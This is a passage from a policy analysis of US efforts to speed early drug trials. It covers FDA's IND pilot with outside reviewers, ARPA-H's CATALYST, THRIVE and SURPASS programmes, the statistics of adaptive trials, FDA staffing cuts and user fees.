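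MRCT Center (2026) wanted FDA to publish the operating rules as a draft and take comments on them before starting. It also urged the agency to treat the first participants as a stress test of the model. FDA held no second round of comments and published a design it called final three weeks after the comment period ended.

Moving this quickly has drawbacks, but a pilot is a reasonable place to make mistakes, provided FDA is willing to change the rules along the way. Few companies are involved, each can return to the ordinary route, and FDA can still stop an unsafe trial. Haste is harder to excuse in measuring the results, because FDA cannot go back and collect information that nobody recorded at the start.

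### The precedent in medical devices

FDA has used outside reviewers before. In 1996 it began a voluntary pilot in which private organisations reviewed applications for certain lower-risk medical devices, and Congress put the scheme into law the following year. The scheme covers devices, such as a new model of a common blood pressure monitor, whose makers must show that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on the market.

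The device maker sends its application to an FDA-accredited organisation, which reviews the file and sends FDA a recommendation. FDA then has 30 days to decide. The maker pays the reviewer a negotiated fee instead of FDA's usual fee. The law excludes the riskiest devices.

After more than twenty-five years, the scheme still handles only a small share of device applications. A major problem was that FDA staff often repeated the outside review, so a company that had paid for one review had to wait for another, and FDA saved little work. In its fee agreement with device makers for 2018 to 2022, FDA promised to improve the scheme, by then two decades old, with the aim of ending routine repeat reviews.

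The IND pilot could have the same problem. FDA's reviewers would save time by trusting a QRI's work, but they would then depend on an adviser with a financial interest. Checking everything again would be safer for participants but save the agency no time. FDA has promised to keep full oversight, so its reviewers seem more likely to repeat the work at first.

In some ways, outside review suits devices better than new drugs. A reviewer can compare a new blood pressure monitor with an old one and test it against published standards. A first-in-human trial often involves a molecule that no person has taken, so the reviewer must judge how well tests in rats predict its effects in people. Device makers also avoid FDA's fee by using an outside reviewer, but FDA charges no fee for an IND.

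The rules on independence differ too. An accredited device reviewer may not design, make or sell devices, and FDA's guidance has treated consulting for manufacturers on specific devices as a sign of a conflict of interest. A QRI, however, advises a company on its specific drug. FDA would therefore need to be more careful about relying on a QRI's opinion than on an accredited device reviewer's.

But this also means the pilot can succeed where the device scheme struggled. A device reviewer is useful mainly if FDA accepts the recommendation, whereas a QRI can help even if FDA ignores its opinion, because a company with better advice may run fewer unnecessary studies and file a clearer IND. The device scheme's poor record is therefore a reason to doubt that the pilot will save FDA time, but weaker evidence about whether it will save companies time.

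### What a small group of volunteers can show

FDA wants to see better INDs, fewer holds and requests for information, earlier discovery of problems, and a shorter time to the start of Phase 1. Nguyen wrote on 27 October, three days before applications closed, that the agency had not yet developed measures for these outcomes.

Some of these outcomes could improve without any real gain. If FDA asks its questions in September, while the company is still preparing, it will make fewer formal requests during the 30-day review in January, even if reviewers ask as many questions in total as before. A company that learns from early feedback that its drug is too dangerous may also never file, so the drug would not be counted among the holds. FDA can avoid both problems by counting questions from the first contact and reporting on every drug that enters the pilot.

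Holds are also too rare for FDA to learn much from them in a small group. If the agency normally puts 10% of first INDs on hold and chooses 20 companies for the pilot, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 20 received a hold even if the pilot made no difference. To show reliably that the pilot had cut the rate from 10% to 5%, FDA would need roughly 430 INDs in the pilot and as many outside it.

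HHS reports that the time companies take to prepare an IND varies by almost 700 days, so a standard deviation of about 150 days is plausible. The average for 20 companies would then have a margin of error of roughly 66 days either way. If the pilot saved six months, the saving would probably stand out from chance variation, but a saving of one month would not.

Bias is therefore a bigger problem than chance. The companies volunteered, chose their own advisers and then passed FDA's selection, so they are probably better organised than the average sponsor and might have filed quickly without the pilot. FDA's staff will also know which companies are taking part, and may answer them faster because the agency's leaders want the pilot to succeed.

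FDA also has no suitable figure to compare the pilot's results with. The agency says it wants to shorten the time from the start of the work needed for an IND to the start of the first trial. HHS's 380-day figure covers only part of that period, from the request for a pre-IND meeting until the company files the IND, so comparing the pilot's results with it would be meaningless.

The National Center for Health Research wants an independent evaluation of the pilot. That would guard against interpreting the results too favorably, but the evaluator would still need a comparison group. If FDA has more suitable applicants than places, it could fill some of the places by lottery and follow the companies that missed out as a comparison group. With 20 companies in each group and the same spread as before, the margin of error would be about three months. The comparison could therefore test the claimed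 benefit of 6 to 12 months, but it couldn't measure a small one.

A lottery would be unpopular with the companies that lost, and it would give FDA less control over the mix of drugs. An easier option is to match each participant with a company on the ordinary route that has the same type of drug and about as much experience. Matching cannot remove every difference, since a company's eagerness to join is hard to measure, but it would be much better than no comparison.

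Neither design would show which part of the pilot works, because participants get a QRI, repeated feedback from FDA and an early start on ethics review together. If they finish four months sooner, companies might credit the QRI, an expensive adviser, when the early start saved most of the time. FDA could give a few companies the extra feedback without a QRI. It should also record how many hours its reviewers spend on each IND, including the early exchanges, because it will eventually have to decide whether it has enough staff to offer those exchanges to every company.

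## Computer models, gene-therapy platforms and trials without phases

FDA's pilot could get a company to its first trial sooner, but it doesn't change the trial itself. ARPA-H is funding research into other ways of testing drugs, from computer models that predict side effects to trials that run continuously from the first dose to the final result. HHS described four of these programmes in its June roadmap and launched a fifth, SURPASS, on 30 September. They are research programmes, so companies outside the funded teams still follow the usual rules.

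### A computer model of the human body

CATALYST is meant to produce models that predict a drug's effects in people before anyone takes it. ARPA-H's *Computational ADME Tox AnaLYsis for Safer Therapeutics (CATALYST)* (2024), a draft call for proposals, describes the animal studies behind today's INDs as "poorly predictive" and proposes replacing them, especially those in "higher-order mammals". For a small molecule, these would mostly be dogs and monkeys.

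A model would first estimate how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and gets rid of a drug, then predict which organs the drug might harm. The maker of the bowel tablet might enter the molecule's structure, the proteins it binds to and how fast liver cells in a dish break it down. The model would estimate how much of the drug reaches the liver at each dose and how likely it is to cause damage there, along with a measure of confidence. ARPA-H also wants the models to be explainable, so that a reviewer can see what a prediction is based on.

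To get enough data, the teams would combine trial results, medical records and public databases of chemicals and proteins, which ARPA-H warns often have inaccurate or missing labels. Where human data don't exist, they would grow human tissue and measure how it reacts. ARPA-H hopes the models will eventually cover people whom early trials tend to leave out, such as children and pregnant women, but these are also the groups with the least data.

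The programme lasts five years. In the first three, the teams build their models and submit them to FDA for qualification, in which the agency accepts a tool for one stated use. Any sponsor can then rely on the tool for that use without justifying it again. In the last two years, drug companies on the teams would file INDs that use the models in place of animal studies, and ARPA-H would pay for all the studies needed for those INDs.

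Qualifying a model of the whole body would be a big step for FDA. The agency qualified its first AI tool for drug development in December 2025. That tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies, and a pathologist still makes the final decision.

HHS gave no results from CATALYST in June. Proposals were due on 31 January 2025, so a team that started the next day would finish the first stage in early 2028 at the earliest. HHS also described the goal more cautiously than ARPA-H had, as reducing animal testing "where scientifically appropriate".

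### How well software predicts harm

Software still struggles to predict which chemicals will disturb certain processes in human cells, an easier task than CATALYST's. In 2014 a deep-learning system won the Tox21 challenge, a contest on this task run by American government scientists. Ebner and colleagues returned to the original data in *Measuring AI Progress in Drug Discovery* (2025) and found that this system still ranked among the best methods. They could not tell whether the field had made substantial progress in ten years.

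AI has improved a great deal since then, and newer models may do better, but the shortage of human data will limit them too. If a drug badly damages the livers of rats and dogs, its maker normally abandons it, so nobody learns what it would have done to people. The records therefore contain few human results for the most toxic molecules, which are the most important ones for a safety model to detect.

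Suppose 10 of every 100 drug candidates would harm the human liver, and a model catches 80% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 20% of the harmless ones. It would flag 8 harmful candidates and 18 harmless ones, and would miss 2 harmful ones. A company could use such a model to decide which molecules to test first, but relying on it alone would mean discarding the 18 harmless candidates and giving the 2 harmful ones to volunteers.

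Validating a model also requires many drugs already known to be toxic. Even if a model correctly identified all 30 harmful drugs in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%. The test drugs would also have to be new to the model and different enough from the drugs it was trained on. Otherwise, a high score might only show that it recognises drugs similar to those.

The first half of CATALYST's task is more realistic. FDA already accepts computer models of drug levels in the body for some purposes, such as predicting whether one medicine will slow the breakdown of another. Better predictions could help a company choose its first human dose even if FDA still asked for the animal studies.

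### One delivery system, several genetic diseases

In February 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing drug made only for him. He had severe CPS1 deficiency, in which the liver cannot clear ammonia, a waste product of protein that can damage the brain. The drug used fatty particles to carry a gene editor to his liver, along with a guide sequence matched to one of his mutations. The team made the drug in about six months, with NIH funding. After three doses, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

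The result is encouraging, but it comes from one child. His doctors did not take a liver biopsy because of the risk, so they could not measure how many cells the drug had corrected. And few companies will spend months developing a drug for a single patient.

NIH wants its research networks to find ways to move from a trial in one person to a larger Phase 1 or 2 trial. It also plans playbooks that record the scientific, manufacturing and regulatory steps, so that the next team doesn't have to work them out again.

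ARPA-H's THRIVE programme is developing the same idea for groups of inherited diseases. According to Sweetspot's *Treating Hereditary Rare Diseases With In Vivo Precision Genetic Medicines (THRIVE)*, a summary of the call for proposals on a contracts website, teams would build editing and delivery tools and use them to design several one-time treatments. The programme lasts five years and has three parallel parts: designing the medicines, testing them in patients, and working out how to make them affordable enough to remain available in ordinary care. Each team must involve patient groups.

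HHS says THRIVE is exploring umbrella trials. One such trial might cover four liver diseases with five patients each. All 20 patients would receive the same particle and editor, and only the guide would differ. If the particle causes a reaction in one patient in ten, investigators would have a 41% chance of seeing it in a separate trial of five people, but 88% in the umbrella trial.

Each guide would still need its own laboratory tests, and success in one disease would be only indirect evidence for the next. Under a shared protocol, FDA would probably halt all four treatments if a child died and the particle was the likely cause.

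ENGINE and UNICORN, two smaller items in the roadmap that HHS describes together, concern making and testing cell and gene therapies. Their teams are developing software, some of it AI, to reduce failed batches, make products more consistent and predict patients' long-term outcomes. Better manufacturing matters because a failed batch of a therapy made from a patient's own cells can leave that patient without treatment.

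### SURPASS

HHS (2026) announced SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials) as an effort to transform how trials are designed and conducted. In *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, Owens (2026) reports that ARPA-H will choose teams by competitive bidding and support them for five years. Every team must include a drug sponsor, and will probably also include hospitals, statisticians and a company that predicts drug outcomes by computer. The teams will test real drug candidates in the new kinds of trial.

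ARPA-H wants proposals in three technical areas:

- **Phaseless trials**, which would replace the usual sequence of Phase 1, 2 and 3 and need fewer patients.
- **Analysis during the trial**, so that researchers can act on results before the end.
- **Automation** of slow work in running a trial.

The programme's notice describes clinical development as "a continuous learning system rather than a sequence of disconnected trials" (quoted in Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*). Daria Fedyukina, who manages SURPASS, told Owens that the teams must also write blueprints and standards that other American trials can use. She said the FDA had taken part in the planning and regulators would face no surprises.

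Dropping the phases does not necessarily require a new law or rule, since FDA's regulations already let them overlap, and companies have done it before. Merck's first trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab began in 2011 as a small Phase 1 study. As tumours shrank, the company kept adding groups of patients until the trial had more than 1,200, and FDA approved the drug for melanoma in 2014 based on its results.

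ARPA-H also has some experience with adaptive trials through ADAPT, the programme under which it opened its first trials of treatments. ADAPT has three trials, all in cancer, in which doctors change a patient's treatment as the tumour changes. In SURPASS, researchers would also change the trial itself, for example by dropping a dose or adding a drug.

### A seamless trial, step by step

Suppose the bowel company joins a SURPASS team and plans a single trial for ulcerative colitis. Before anyone takes a tablet, the team lists each decision it may make and the result that would trigger it.

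| Stage | Participants | Decision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First doses | 40 healthy volunteers, in groups that take rising doses | Take the three most promising safe doses forward, or stop |
| Choosing a dose | 200 patients: 50 on each dose and 50 on placebo | Keep the best dose, or stop if none looks useful |
| Testing the dose | 300 new patients: 150 on the chosen dose and 150 on placebo | Compare all 200 patients on that dose with all 200 on placebo |

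Ordinarily, separate trials would need 600 patients, with 200 in Phase 2 and then 400 in Phase 3. The seamless trial needs 500 because its final comparison includes 100 patients from the second stage. The hospitals also keep enrolling patients instead of closing one trial and waiting months for contracts and ethics approval for the next.

Using the same patients twice can make a drug look better than it is. Suppose each of the three doses would really bring 30% of patients into remission. The dose that does best in the second stage will, by luck, show a remission rate of about 35% or 36% on average. Some of that luck carries over into the final result. If the tablet does nothing at any dose, an uncorrected final test would wrongly find a benefit about 4.4% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%.

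The team can fix this by requiring stronger evidence at the end. The simplest way is to divide the permitted error by three, one share for each dose. This is stricter than necessary. Statisticians have more efficient methods, but these depend on knowing in advance how the team will choose the dose. If executives look at the data and pick a dose for a reason nobody wrote down, the statisticians can't calculate the right correction.

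### Why repeated looks need a correction

As with FDA's real-time trials, each extra look at the data gives a useless drug another chance to pass. Without a correction, two looks at the 5% level raise the false-positive rate to about 8%, five to 14% and ten to 19%. (Five completely separate trials would give 23%. The figure for repeated looks is lower because each look includes the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.)

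Statisticians solved this decades ago. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same stricter threshold at every look, and Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed thresholds that start extremely strict and approach the usual 5% at the end. The table applies both methods to a trial that would need 500 people for 90% power with a single look. The first five rows give the p-value thresholds.

| | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
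|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| Second look | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| Third look | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| Fourth look | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Fifth look | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall false-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Participants if the trial runs to the end | 500 | About 604 | About 513 |
| Average participants if the drug works as hoped | Not comparable | About 345 | About 375 |

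With the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, the company may have to enrol 13 extra people, but it will enrol 125 fewer on average if its drug works as hoped. The trade-off is worthwhile, and many large trials already use some version of this approach.

The savings shrink if results take a long time to arrive. If hospitals enrol 40 patients a month and doctors measure remission after 12 weeks, about 110 patients will be in the trial without a result at each interim analysis. Stopping the trial then only avoids enrolling more patients. Faster data systems, like those in FDA's two real-time cancer trials, can shorten the delay between a measurement and its analysis, but not the time a bowel takes to heal.

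### Simulating the trial first

Standard formulas cover simple designs, but the team has to run simulations if it plans to drop doses, look at the data several times and perhaps add a second drug halfway through the trial.

A statistician programs the rules into a computer and simulates thousands of trials. In one set the tablet does nothing, and the share of trials that succeed is the false-positive rate. In other sets it works as hoped, only at the highest dose, or in patients with mild but not severe disease. The statistician counts how often each design detects the benefit, how often it picks the right dose and how many people it needs. With 10,000 simulated trials of a useless drug, an estimated false-positive rate of 2.5% would be accurate to about 0.3 percentage points.

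The team can then compare designs before spending much money. It might find that a fifth look saves only a few patients, or that 30 people per dose are too few to choose reliably. But the results apply only to the situations the team simulated. If remission on placebo rises during the trial because hospitals start using a better diet, and no simulation included this, the real error rate may be higher than the simulated rate.

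"Simulation-augmented" may also mean replacing some of the patients on placebo with a computer's predictions of how they would have fared. This is much riskier. Suppose a model predicts that 10% of patients on placebo would go into remission, when the true figure is 15%. If a company gave a useless tablet to 200 people, about 30 would go into remission anyway. A comparison with the predicted 10% would then show a benefit that passes the usual threshold for statistical significance about 60% of the time.

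It is safer for the company to keep a randomised placebo group and use the same model's prediction for each patient to adjust for differences between patients, such as how ill they were at the start. If the correlation between predicted and real outcomes is 0.5, the trial can be about 25% smaller. If the model is bad, the trial can't be made smaller, but the company doesn't get a false result. ARPA-H has not said how much of the evidence in a SURPASS trial could come from simulated patients.

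### The record of earlier trials

Fedyukina told Owens that the savings were hard to quantify, but that SURPASS could aim for "a 10x reduction in the cost of clinical development for a drug". She also saw no reason why it could not cut the time by at least half. No adaptive trial of a new drug has come close to showing a tenfold saving over the whole of clinical development.

RECOVERY, a British platform trial of COVID-19 treatments, showed how fast and simple a large trial can be. It enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and in June its investigators reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing, did not reduce deaths. Ordinary hospital staff enrolled the patients with short forms, and the investigators took much of the follow-up data from national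 health records.

Most of this is hard to copy for a new drug. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, so RECOVERY needed no animal studies or first trial in volunteers. Deaths within 28 days were quick and easy to count. Thousands of patients with the same disease were arriving at hospitals in one health service. A trial of the bowel tablet would need detailed safety checks, months of follow-up and contracts with many separate American hospitals.

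I-SPY 2, an American trial in early breast cancer that began in 2010, is closer to the aim of SURPASS. It tested drugs from several companies against a shared control group, and assigned more patients to the drugs that were doing well against their type of tumour. A drug "graduated" when its results predicted a good chance of success in a later trial of 300 people. Pembrolizumab graduated, and a larger trial then led FDA to approve it for one type of early breast cancer in 2021.

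Another graduate, veliparib, did less well. I-SPY 2 tested it together with carboplatin, an older chemotherapy drug, and estimated that the pair raised the rate at which one type of tumour disappeared from 26% to 51%. In a later Phase 3 trial, patients given carboplatin without veliparib did just as well as those given both. I-SPY 2 had correctly identified a useful combination, but it had no group that could show which drug was responsible. If it had been a phaseless trial leading straight to approval, patients might now be taking veliparib without benefiting from it.

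### What a tenfold saving would take

Owens puts the cost of developing a drug at around $2 billion and cites HHS's figure that more than 90% of candidates fail. Failures account for much of that cost, so better predictions could reduce it substantially, though not tenfold.

Suppose Phase 1 costs $5 million per drug, Phase 2 $20 million and Phase 3 $100 million. At the success rates reported by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, 100 drugs entering Phase 1 would cost about $3.7 billion and produce 11 applications for approval, or roughly $330 million each. If a perfect model let companies drop, right after Phase 1, every drug that would later fail, the cost would halve to about $165 million per application. The cost of the remaining trials would still have to fall by another 80% to reach Fedyukina's target.

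Adaptive designs alone would not achieve the full reduction. In the examples above, the seamless trial used a sixth fewer patients, and early stopping cut the number by a quarter on average when the drug worked. Most of the remaining reduction would have to come from a lower cost per patient, which is the purpose of the automation work. RECOVERY shows that a trial can be very cheap if hospitals collect little extra data. SURPASS would have to find out how much of the data in a new drug's trial FDA could do without.

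Halving the time is more plausible, but it also takes more than removing the gaps between phases. If the three phases take seven years, including two gaps of nine months each, removing the gaps saves about a fifth of the time. The rest of the saving would have to come from faster enrolment or from outcomes that doctors can measure sooner. But an early outcome can mislead, as when a drug shrinks tumours without helping patients live longer.

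Small companies also normally use the pause after Phase 2 to show investors the results and raise money for Phase 3. In a seamless trial those results have to stay confidential, because publishing them could influence doctors and patients while the trial continues. The company would need either the money for the whole trial near the start or investors willing to accept an independent committee's recommendation to continue.

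Manufacturing raises a similar difficulty. FDA's June lists let a sponsor put off validating test methods and developing a commercial manufacturing process until the drug has shown some promise. In a seamless trial, hundreds of patients may need tablets soon after the first volunteers have taken theirs. The company would have to do much of that expensive work early, including for drugs that later fail, or pause the trial until the work is done.

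### Doubts about the method

Statisticians have argued about adaptive trials for years. Many accept early stopping rules because the corrections are well understood. They disagree more about assigning extra patients to the treatment that seems to be working best, as I-SPY 2 did. One concern that Michael Proschan and Scott Evans raised in their 2020 paper, *Resist the Temptation of Response-Adaptive Randomization*, was that patients who join a trial late can differ from those who join early. If later patients are healthier and more of them get the drug, the drug will look better than it is.

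A platform trial that never closes has a related problem with its shared control group. A drug that joins in 2029 could save money by using data from patients given placebo in 2027, but the comparison would be poor if ordinary care had improved in between. Comparing each drug only with people randomised during the same period is safer but saves less money.

The sharpest public criticism of SURPASS came from Doctors for America, a group of doctors and medical trainees. Its 5 October statement, *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026), warned that smaller trials and simulated controls could miss rare or delayed harms until many people were taking the drug. The group also objected that nobody had explained how teams would validate their models or who would audit AI systems that handle safety reports. It wanted ARPA-H and the FDA to publish the validation criteria, require independent review and keep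 human evidence as the basis for approval.

The concern about rare harms is sound. In the example, 250 patients would take the chosen dose on the ordinary route and 200 in the seamless trial. For a side effect that affects one patient in 200, the chance of seeing at least one case falls from 71% to 63%. This loss is modest, and a requirement to follow more patients after approval could partly make up for it. The chance would fall much further if a trial replaced half its patients with simulations.

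Doctors for America also called SURPASS, together with FDA's other proposals, a revolutionary change in drug approval. That goes too far for now, because SURPASS does not change FDA's standards, and FDA can still refuse a team that produces weak evidence. The group's request for criteria set in advance is easier to support, because setting criteria in advance is also what makes adaptive trials reliable.

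### Three companion projects

ARPA-H announced three related projects on the same day, and had already awarded contracts for at least two of them. According to UT News' *UT Takes Leading Role in National Effort To Modernize Clinical Trials* (2026), the company Evidence Health leads both, with the University of Texas's Dell Medical School as its main academic partner.

The first, STACK, aims to prepare more hospitals and clinics to run trials. It combines reusable contracts, software that connects different data systems, and community health workers who help patients with problems such as transport and childcare. Owens adds that AI would help sites start faster, including those that have never hosted a trial. STACK addresses the slow contracts and long journeys that the rest of TrialBlazer has the least power to change. But development will include tests on existing or synthetic records and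 simulated trial procedures, and these tests cannot show whether a rural clinic can keep its nurses or persuade its patients to take part.

An earlier ARPA-H initiative to solve this problem, called ACTR, aimed to let 90% of eligible Americans join a trial within 30 minutes of home (Wake Forest CTSI, *ARPA-H Launches Groundbreaking Funding Opportunity To Improve Clinical Trials*, 2024). The Texas announcement includes no comparable target for STACK.

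COMMONS, the second project, will build a national collection of research data in a common format, with software that enforces the permissions patients and hospitals have given. Dell Medical School will contribute the first data. The team will check whether analyses of the collection reproduce established findings, and whether the collection can reliably identify patients who may qualify for a trial. The first check is sensible because medical records often make a treatment look better or worse than a randomised trial does. It would be more convincing if the team published its analysis plan before looking at the data.

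The third project is meant to help people with complex cancers benefit from their own medical data and navigate the health system.

### Money and bidding

ARPA-H had not published a budget for SURPASS by October, when Doctors for America complained about the omission. A single large late-stage trial can cost $100 million. ARPA-H could pay for a complete test of the idea if it gave each team that much, but a team with a tenth of it would probably have to stop after the early stages or rely on its drug company to fund the rest. Companies may be reluctant to risk their best drug on an experimental design.

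The bidding was still at an early stage in early December. ARPA-H had named no winning teams, so nobody outside the agency knew which drugs or diseases SURPASS would cover. The five years of funding would start in 2027, and a drug that enters its first trial during that time may well not be approved before the funding ends in about 2032.

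## FDA's staff, its fees and the bills in Congress

TrialBlazer gives FDA's reviewers extra work. In the pilot, they comment on parts of an IND months before the whole file arrives, and they also have to revise several draft guidances after public comment. FDA has far fewer people to do this than it had at the end of 2024.

### A fifth fewer people

FDA's drug centre reviews most trials of new drugs, and its biologics centre reviews trials of vaccines and of cell and gene therapies. FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* gives the number of staff at each.

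| Date | Drug centre | Biologics centre | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of October 2024 | 6,044 | 1,373 | 7,417 |
| End of September 2025 | 4,951 | 1,149 | 6,100 |
| End of December 2025 | 4,888 | 1,122 | 6,010 |

The two centres lost 19% of their staff in fifteen months. If the workload stayed the same, each remaining employee had about 23% more to do. The drug centre hired only 24 people between January and September 2025, compared with 546 in the year to September 2024.

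The cuts began in February 2025, when the administration laid off about 1,000 recent hires at FDA, according to Precision Medicine Online's *Former FDA Officials Express Concerns Around Remaining Expertise, Political Influence at Agency*. Many of them worked on medical devices, and many got their jobs back after a court order. In March, HHS announced that it would cut up to 10,000 more jobs across the department.

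HHS said at the time that this cut would not affect drug reviewers. Makary, then commissioner, said that the agency was merging support offices such as travel and IT, and that he had rejected plans to combine the units that review products (BioSpace, *FDA misses another deadline amid staff exodus, structural disruptions*). But the agency later said it had lost a fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). The two accounts are compatible, because reviewers who keep their jobs in a layoff can still resign or retire.

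### What happened to reviews

Despite its staff losses, FDA met nearly all its review deadlines for the 53 novel drugs it approved in 2025, according to an Endpoints News analysis summarised in The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*. But counting only approved drugs leaves out those that FDA rejected and those still waiting for a decision.

RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, found that in the third quarter of 2025 FDA missed 11% of its deadlines, up from an average of 4%, and its approval rate fell from about 87% to 73% (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*). These figures cover only one quarter. Missed deadlines are the better sign of strain, because weaker applications could also lower the approval rate.

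Neither analysis covers INDs, where a shortage of reviewers would have different effects. FDA can be late in deciding on a marketing application, but a first trial may start thirty days after FDA receives the IND unless the agency objects. An overworked reviewer might therefore overlook a danger, or impose a clinical hold for lack of time to settle a question with the company. FDA might also answer more requests for pre-IND meetings in writing, which takes less staff time but gives the company no chance to follow up on an unclear answer.

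### Three commissioners in a year

FDA's leadership has changed as well as its staff. Two heads of the drug centre, George Tidmarsh and Richard Pazdur, left in the last two months of 2025. Makary resigned on 12 May 2026, under pressure from the White House after a dispute over flavoured e-cigarettes, according to The FDA Group's *House Appropriators Tell FDA to Accelerate its IND Sign-Off*. Kyle Diamantas, the agency's top food official, took over as acting commissioner and was in charge when HHS launched TrialBlazer six weeks later.

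In mid-November, President Trump withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for permanent commissioner because she was losing support among Republican senators. On 30 November, Kennedy named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner (ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026)). Brenner was FDA's second-in-command until May, then advised Kennedy. Kennedy also said that Jeff Vacirca would become deputy commissioner for drugs early in 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

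Some analysts now expect FDA to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). Democrats take control of the Senate in January, which will make it harder to confirm a Republican nominee. An acting commissioner can normally serve only 210 days, so FDA may need another around the middle of 2027, while Congress is deciding how to fund drug reviews.

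Brenner is unlikely to abandon TrialBlazer, because the secretary who launched it chose her. The greater risk is that each new leader brings different priorities. The live cancer trials have already lost momentum since Makary left, and FDA is due to finalize the list of companies in the IND pilot by 18 December, during the latest handover.

### Cancelled grants at NIH

While HHS was planning to bring trials back to the United States, NIH cancelled funding for some that were already there. Vishal Patel and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025 that 383 of about 11,000 NIH-funded trials had lost grants between the end of February and mid-August that year. More than 74,000 people had enrolled in the 383 trials. The administration said it was cancelling grants that did not match its priorities, and NIH later restored some of them, partly because of court orders.

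Only about 3.5% of the trials lost funding. Few of those were the kind of first trial that a drug company takes to Melbourne or Shanghai, and some had already finished. But a hospital that loses a grant may have to lay off research nurses that companies need for their own trials. TrialBlazer also relies on NIH's hospital networks to reach rural patients, and hospitals will be slower to hire for that work if they think a grant might end halfway through a study.

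In September, Representative Jake Auchincloss, who is drafting the most ambitious trial bill in Congress, visited a medical school in his home state of Massachusetts. He discussed both changes in federal funding and ways to run trials in ordinary care, according to *U.S. Rep. Jake Auchincloss visits UMass Chan to discuss research funding cuts* (Sargent, 2026).

### How companies pay for FDA's reviews

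Drug companies have paid fees to FDA under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) since 1992. In the year to September 2026, an application to sell a drug cost $4.68 million if it contained clinical data, and companies paid $442,213 a year for each approved product covered by PDUFA (PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*). The product fees bring in 80% of the fee revenue. Filing an IND is free, so companies with drugs on the market help pay for FDA's work on first trials by companies that have none.

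FDA requested $7.2 billion for fiscal 2027, of which $3.9 billion would come from fees of all kinds (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA budget proposal*). The drug fees come with a five-year agreement in which FDA promises the industry certain deadlines and services. The current agreement ends on 30 September 2027, and FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees unless Congress renews it by then (BIO, 2026).

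FDA published a draft of the next agreement in August 2026. It must send the final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Under the draft, a company that asked for an in-person pre-IND meeting would have to justify the request, and FDA would have to give a specific reason if it answered in writing instead. An outside firm would study how well this worked, with first results due in March 2030.

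FDA would also set aside enough money to bring staffing of the fee programme back to its fiscal 2025 level. That level could mean very different numbers of staff, because the drug centre began the year with 6,044 people and ended it with 4,951. The programme's base revenue would fall by about $48 million, mostly because of expected savings on administration. At a meeting in April, patient and consumer groups doubted that FDA had enough people to deliver what it was promising, according to minutes from FDA (2026).

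### Half price for an American Phase 1 trial

The part of the fee package closest to TrialBlazer's aims would halve the application fee for some drugs. To qualify, an application must include data from at least one Phase 1 trial "anchored in the United States" that began after 1 October 2027 (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)). FDA first wanted to charge companies $10 million for running their first human trial abroad. The industry persuaded the agency to offer a discount instead, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026).

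The discount would be worth $2.34 million at 2026 rates, but only to a company whose drug gets as far as an application. About 11 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get that far, based on the success rates given earlier. The discount is therefore worth roughly $260,000 on average to a company choosing where to run its first trial. If the trial costs $5 million at home and half as much in China, running it there saves $2.5 million straight away.

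The bowel company would probably gain nothing from the discount. Small businesses already pay no fee for their first application, and the draft keeps this waiver for companies based in the United States. Small foreign companies would lose the waiver, so they would have more reason to seek the discount.

The timing also weakens the offer. If the three phases take seven years, a drug that enters its first trial in October 2027 will be ready for an application in late 2034, but the new agreement ends in September 2032. Unless the trials go unusually fast, the company has to trust Congress to keep the discount in the following renewal.

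A company might also qualify while still running its first trial abroad. Sponsors often run several Phase 1 trials of one drug, for example to see whether food changes how the body absorbs it. The requirement for "at least one" US trial could allow a company to give the first doses in Australia and run the food study in Texas. FDA told the industry in February that it was still working out the definitions but expected that trials would have to start in the United States, according to minutes from FDA (2026). To close the gap, Congress or FDA would have to specify that the first-in-human trial must take place in the United States.

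Companies that stay abroad could pay for the discount. FDA sets the application fee each year to raise a fifth of its target revenue. If it kept that method and half of all applicants qualified, the full fee would have to rise by a third, to about $6.2 million, and the reduced fee would be $3.1 million. The higher full fee would partly restore the penalty the industry had resisted. The fee change requires a law, so Congress could still drop or rewrite it.

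### The bills of 2026

In April, FDA asked Congress for a new route into Phase 1. The request was one of 27 legislative proposals in the agency's budget documents, according to Karst (2026), *FDA’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget is Chock-Full of Legislative Proposals*. Several members of Congress have their own plans.

| Proposal | Effect on early trials | Backers | Last known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's 2027 budget request | Optional, lighter alternative to the usual IND for some Phase 1 trials | The administration | Sent to Congress in April 2026 |
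| House funding bill for 2027 | Accompanying report tells FDA to ask for less in first INDs and suggests an Australian-style pilot | House Appropriations Committee | Passed the House 213–210; Senate committee postponed its version |
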